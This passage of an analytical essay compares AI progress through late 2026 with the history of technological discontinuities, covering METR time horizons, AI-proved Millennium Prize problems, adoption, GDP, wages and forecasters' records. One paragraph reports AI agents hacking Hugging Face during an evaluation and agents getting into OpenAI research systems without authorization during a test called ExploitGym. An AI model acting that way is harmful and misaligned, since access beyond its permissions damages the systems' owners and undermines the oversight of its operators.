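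The argument about materials is somewhat overstated, since the largest AI systems need advanced chips that few companies can make. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips modest and defensible, but not a way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. They are probably right, because copying a stolen or published model takes far less computing power than training one.

However, if nuclear weapons are a poor analogy for AI, their record also offers little reassurance about it. Scarce fuel helped limit the bomb to a few countries, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say AI has no such bottleneck. If AI ever became as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, eight decades without nuclear war would be little reason to expect the same luck or restraint. The differences they list also don't change the fact that a technology can do great harm without any firm or household adopting it, as the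 bomb did when it destroyed two cities in 1945.

### Who has to prove what?

Narayanan and Kapoor write that rapid economic change from rapid gains in capability would be completely inconsistent with the history of AI, and that they see no reason to expect that to change. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a break from that history. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, discussed this burden of proof in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He suggests that when people find a forecast "too wild", they usually have some simple comparison in mind that makes it look unlikely. For example, a prediction that a startup will be the next Google looks unlikely because so few startups become that successful.

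Karnofsky thought there was a 15 to 30 percent chance that this is the most important century in history, largely because of AI. To see how much evidence that claim needs, he estimated the chance for any given century. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on the definition of "human". If the future is as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, so a given century has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. He gets the same figure by assuming that people will found a lasting galaxy-wide civilization at some point in the next 1,000 centuries.

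The evidence has to favor the claim by about 180 to 1 to raise its probability from one in 1,000 to 15 percent, and by about 430 to 1 to raise it to 30 percent. Karnofsky finds some of this evidence outside AI. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and the first programmable computers are less than a century old. These facts show that the present is unusual, but not that AI will cause a break.

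Karnofsky accepts that two centuries of steady growth are a good reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. But growth has mostly sped up over the past ten thousand years, so the steady centuries could be a pause. He also disputes that AI researchers have wrongly predicted human-level machines many times. By his account, they widely expected such machines only between 1956 and about 1973, and the 1980s boom was mainly about expert systems, which were commercial programs for narrow tasks. If so, Hanson's cycles of AI booms are weaker evidence, because the earlier booms were not repeated failures of the same forecast. Karnofsky notes that Open Philanthropy produced most of the studies he relied on.

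Hanson and Karnofsky disagree mainly about how to read history, as Fisher and Severini would expect. Hanson starts with steam, while Karnofsky starts with farming. Fisher and Severini's account fits the dispute among Narayanan, Kapoor and Alexander less well. All three accept that electricity took decades, but they disagree about whether a machine can do the adapting that people did in every earlier case. The history of steam and electricity cannot settle that question, because neither technology was capable of doing the adapting itself.

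Narayanan and Kapoor warn that combining their view with that of *AI 2027* could produce an inconsistent mix, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. But in the same guide they allow that readers can accept their economic argument and reject the one about safety, as Thompson does. On that view, the history of electricity is a reasonable guide to wages and output as long as people do most of the reorganizing, but a poor guide to what an attacker or an escaped system could do in a week.

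## How has AI up to late 2026 compared with the record?

By the end of 2026, AI was improving faster than most forecasters had expected, and people had adopted it faster than they adopted the personal computer. But the American economy was still growing at rates it had often reached before.

### A jump or a steeper trend?

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, that the model completes in half of its attempts. On the original tasks, the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It reached about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities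 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for publicly available models, on new and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

At the old pace, the horizon would have grown from one hour to about seven in twenty months. Reaching 27 hours would have taken nearly two more doublings, or about 13 more months. AI was therefore about 13 months ahead of its earlier trend, far short of the ten years that mark a discontinuity. The new tasks make the comparison rough, but no plausible correction would turn 13 months into ten years.

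A technology that improves this fast can hardly ever meet the ten-year test. Ten years of the old trend is about 17 doublings, so to count as even a moderate jump, a model in November 2026 would have needed a horizon of about a million hours, or roughly 500 years of one person's full-time work.

A lasting change of slope is easier to detect, and there is good evidence of one. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found a clear acceleration on several measures around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's figures show a sharper change two years later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses how well 13 OpenAI models predict a fixed sample of the company's code that was kept out of their training. The measure, log-perplexity,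 is roughly how unlikely a model rated each actual next piece of text, on average, so lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or about seven times as fast.

Nine months at the new rate equal a little more than five years at the old one, so OpenAI was about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend by November. If the new rate lasts, the lead will pass ten years in the autumn of 2027. Under the rules of AI Impacts' historical survey, that would probably count as a lasting speed-up rather than a jump, because the gain would have come from more than one model.

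METR's time horizons are uncertain, but their growth rate is less so. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The data are weakest for the longest tasks. At the start of 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

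The same proportional gain in time horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how task difficulty for AI changes with length. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024, so the recent doublings were probably harder than many of the earlier ones, yet they came faster.

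The speed-up may be limited to work that a computer can check. Companies improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and success is easier to recognize in coding or mathematics than in choosing a research direction. METR's new tests included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

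Ordinary work is messier than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI's work inside their companies. Both used a stricter standard, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (implying about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (implying about 9 minutes).

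Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. In early May, the best model METR had tested had an 80 percent horizon of about three hours, some fifteen times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Part may come from tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses, since a few impossible tasks can put 80 percent success out of reach. Even so, a model that can finish a day-long benchmark task may fail one time in five at a quarter-hour job in a real company, and employers care about how it does on the real job.

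### Famous proofs

Mathematics looks more like a real jump. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians had solved one by 2003 and no others by the summer of 2026. In September OpenAI published an AI solution to a second, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the solution seemed correct and that AI had settled hundreds of other open problems by October. In November researchers used AI to prove a third, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

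Two more problems were solved within three months, which equals about fifty years of progress at the old rate of one problem in 26 years. By the formula, that is a moderate discontinuity. But one solved problem hardly establishes a trend, and AI Impacts discounted Columbus's second voyage for much the same reason.

The jump also resembles the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, which suddenly broke the record for crossing the ocean after years of steady gains in airplane speed. Models likewise improved for years at hard problems with known answers. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very difficult math problems, the best score rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026. A famous problem stays unsolved until a system can supply the whole proof, so a small improvement can be enough to solve it.

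Todd knew about the test scores and still gave AI only a 7 percent chance of such a result by December 2027, partly because solving problems with known answers seemed far from having new ideas. The proofs are best described as the result of a fast trend that people failed to extrapolate, and nobody knew how far AI had to improve before it could produce them.

Proving famous theorems is also one narrow part of what AI can do. In the AI Impacts data, large jumps were common in features such as the size of a ship but absent from measures of overall value. The Riemann hypothesis had been one of the best-known open questions in mathematics for more than 160 years, but its proof does not by itself make a hospital or a factory run better.

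### Who uses AI, and for how much of their work

OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used its products every week, up from 100 million in 2023. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and compared the answers with older surveys about computers and the internet. They count each technology's age from its first mass-market product.

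| Technology | Counted from | Share of American adults using it about three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM's PC, 1981 | about 20% |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | about 30% |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | about 55% |

Most adults had therefore tried AI within well under ten years, which is abrupt by the test used for earlier technologies. The choice of starting date makes adoption look faster, because researchers had been working on AI since 1956. Users also needed no new equipment, since anyone with a phone or a laptop could open ChatGPT.

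A person who once asked a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user in such surveys. The share of work done with AI is much smaller. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, whereas most forecasters had expected 4 percent. In the Census Bureau's survey of American businesses, about one firm in ten was using AI to produce goods or services in the autumn of 2025, up from fewer than one in 25 two years earlier.

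The share of work tasks that AI assists with may be rising quickly from this low level. Todd forecast 12 percent by 2027, which would mean a doubling in one to two years. If that pace held, three doublings would take the share from 5.7 percent to about 46 percent between the end of 2028 and the end of 2031. That would be within ten years of ChatGPT, so work would count as an abrupt case too. By comparison, computers' share of the services that American firms got from their equipment doubled roughly every two and a half years in the 1980s, although that share measures something different. The projection could easily be too high, because the easiest tasks come first. A task that AI assists with also still needs a person.

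Spending on AI has also grown fast but is still small relative to the world economy. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion, less than 0.1 percent of world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year.

### Growth, pay and accidents

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of November 25. That is above the average of a little over 3 percent a year since the late 1940s, but single quarters have often been as strong, and a break from the record would require a lasting, several-fold speed-up. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at the low end of its range over the past two years. During the computer and internet boom of 1995 to 2004, output per hour grew by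 nearly 3 percent a year.

Much of what AI has added to output so far comes from building data centers. The economist Jason Furman estimated on November 9 that building and equipping them had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent. The gain is small for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in the country's history because most of the money buys imported equipment, which counts toward other countries' output. The gain is about 0.6 percent if the effects of the accompanying stock market boom are included. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

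These figures fit the early part of the J-curve, in which firms pay to reorganize before they benefit, but they would look much the same if the benefits never came. Electric motors had been in American factories for about three decades before productivity surged, while generative AI had been on general sale for only four years by late 2026.

The most unusual economic figure is the share of American income that went to employees' wages and benefits, which was 49.6 percent in the third quarter. The International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. AI is unlikely to be the main cause, because the share has fallen for most of the time since 1970, when it was about 58 percent. AI could speed up the decline if it shifts income from workers to the owners of chips and software, but the overall share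 is not enough to tell whether that has started. According to Todd, large effects on employment had not appeared by October.

The serious incidents of 2026 came from AI systems that no customer had adopted. Agents hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and OpenAI reported a breach of its own infrastructure on July 19. According to the company's account, linked in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), agents used one another's work to get into research systems without authorization during a test called ExploitGym. Neither incident comes close to the deaths or failed states that would count as a break. Lindblom's method can handle mistakes of this size, since a company can find and fix the vulnerability.

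By the test for consequences, the United States was muddling through in 2026. But the same could have been said of Britain in 1800 and of American factories in 1910, so this result covers only the early years of AI, whose largest effects, if they come, are still ahead.

### How the forecasters did

Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI's progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. What they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months.

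| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task completed 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in spring 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
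| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and jobs by now | No (most forecasters) | No |

The misses on capability are less independent than they look. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or fade, and Todd often forecast a point halfway between the two. The trend lasted, so everyone who had hedged this way was wrong on several questions at once. People also tended to treat exponential growth as linear, so that after seeing a score rise from 2 to 4 percent, they expected 10 percent to become 12, when on a steady exponential curve it would reach 20 in the same time.

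An older and more systematic test gives a similar result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast dangers to humanity. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of their shorter-term questions were known. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall, but not on the AI questions. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and the specialists 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A Google DeepMind system did so in July 2025.

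The institute's newer panel, which has polled experts, superforecasters and the public since June 2025, was closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. This happened within about a year of the panel's launch. One event cannot prove a 60 percent forecast wrong, but few people who expected this by 2040 expected it within the first year.

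Starting from base rates probably made superforecasters less accurate about AI capabilities, because few past trends had moved so fast, and more accurate about the economy, because new technologies have nearly always taken years to show up in GDP.

Public figures who promised more than gains in capability have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The one correct prediction was the Olympiad medal. Three of the misses were predictions about work: that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90 percent of code, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth was Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the loudest claims, so its 20 percent success rate reflects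 the people who make them more than forecasters in general.

The scenario *AI 2027* did well for such a dramatic forecast. In February 2026, two of its writers calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July, when they had more data. At that pace, a year of events in the scenario takes about 16 months.

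Correcting for past misses can also go too far. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had often thought her forecasts too cautious, guessed that the 50 percent time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, a model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why her guess now looked far too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours, on a different set of tasks, was close to her original guess.

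### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The widest disagreement is about whether AI will soon do AI research largely by itself. The main new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, took out most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

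Some of the speed-up may be a one-time gain. dprkay redrew METR's graph of the abilities of Anthropic's models and found that the data fit well with a jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend about 1.6 times as steep as before. If that reading is right, projections that assume the pace has doubled overstate future progress.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, treats the estimate as a turning point. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that it implies progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Under even the most aggressive version of the group's own model, which was less than three months old, the chance of that was below 4 percent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They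 mean AI good enough that a company would rather have it alone than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo expected this soonest, and he gave only even odds of it happening before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several extrapolations, most of which give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods project the same recent acceleration forward. The group also could not establish why its model had been so wrong, so it has reason to treat its new estimate as uncertain.

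Others had also brought their forecasts forward by the end of November. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on November 27, the researcher Ege Erdil still expected a longer wait.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
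| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | A runaway speed-up that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
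| Median superforecaster | April–May 2026 | AI better than most top professionals at all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047 |
| Median expert | April–May 2026 | Same | 2050 |

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The dates are for AI on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost. They assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80 percent chance. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it arrives in 2039 or earlier.

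Different definitions cannot explain the gap, because AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would meet most of the panel's standard, apart from conditions such as price, and the AI Futures Project thinks such AI could come 20 years sooner. Timing explains some of the gap, since the survey closed on May 11, before the famous proofs and METR's study of Anthropic. The panel's short-range forecasts were already falling behind events while the survey was open. Its median expert expected the longest 80 percent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and on May 8 METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

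The panelists also compared AI with earlier technologies, using a scale on which electricity is a "technology of the century" and farming a "technology of the millennium". On average, the experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be on the level of electricity, and a 35 percent chance that it would be on the level of farming or higher. People who answered both surveys had placed AI slightly lower nine months earlier.

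These forecasts are unsettled and may change again. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which tracks individual forecasters from 2023 to 2026, shows their dates moving closer in 2023 and 2024, further away in 2025 and closer again in 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later in 2025, months before the acceleration that led them to now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.
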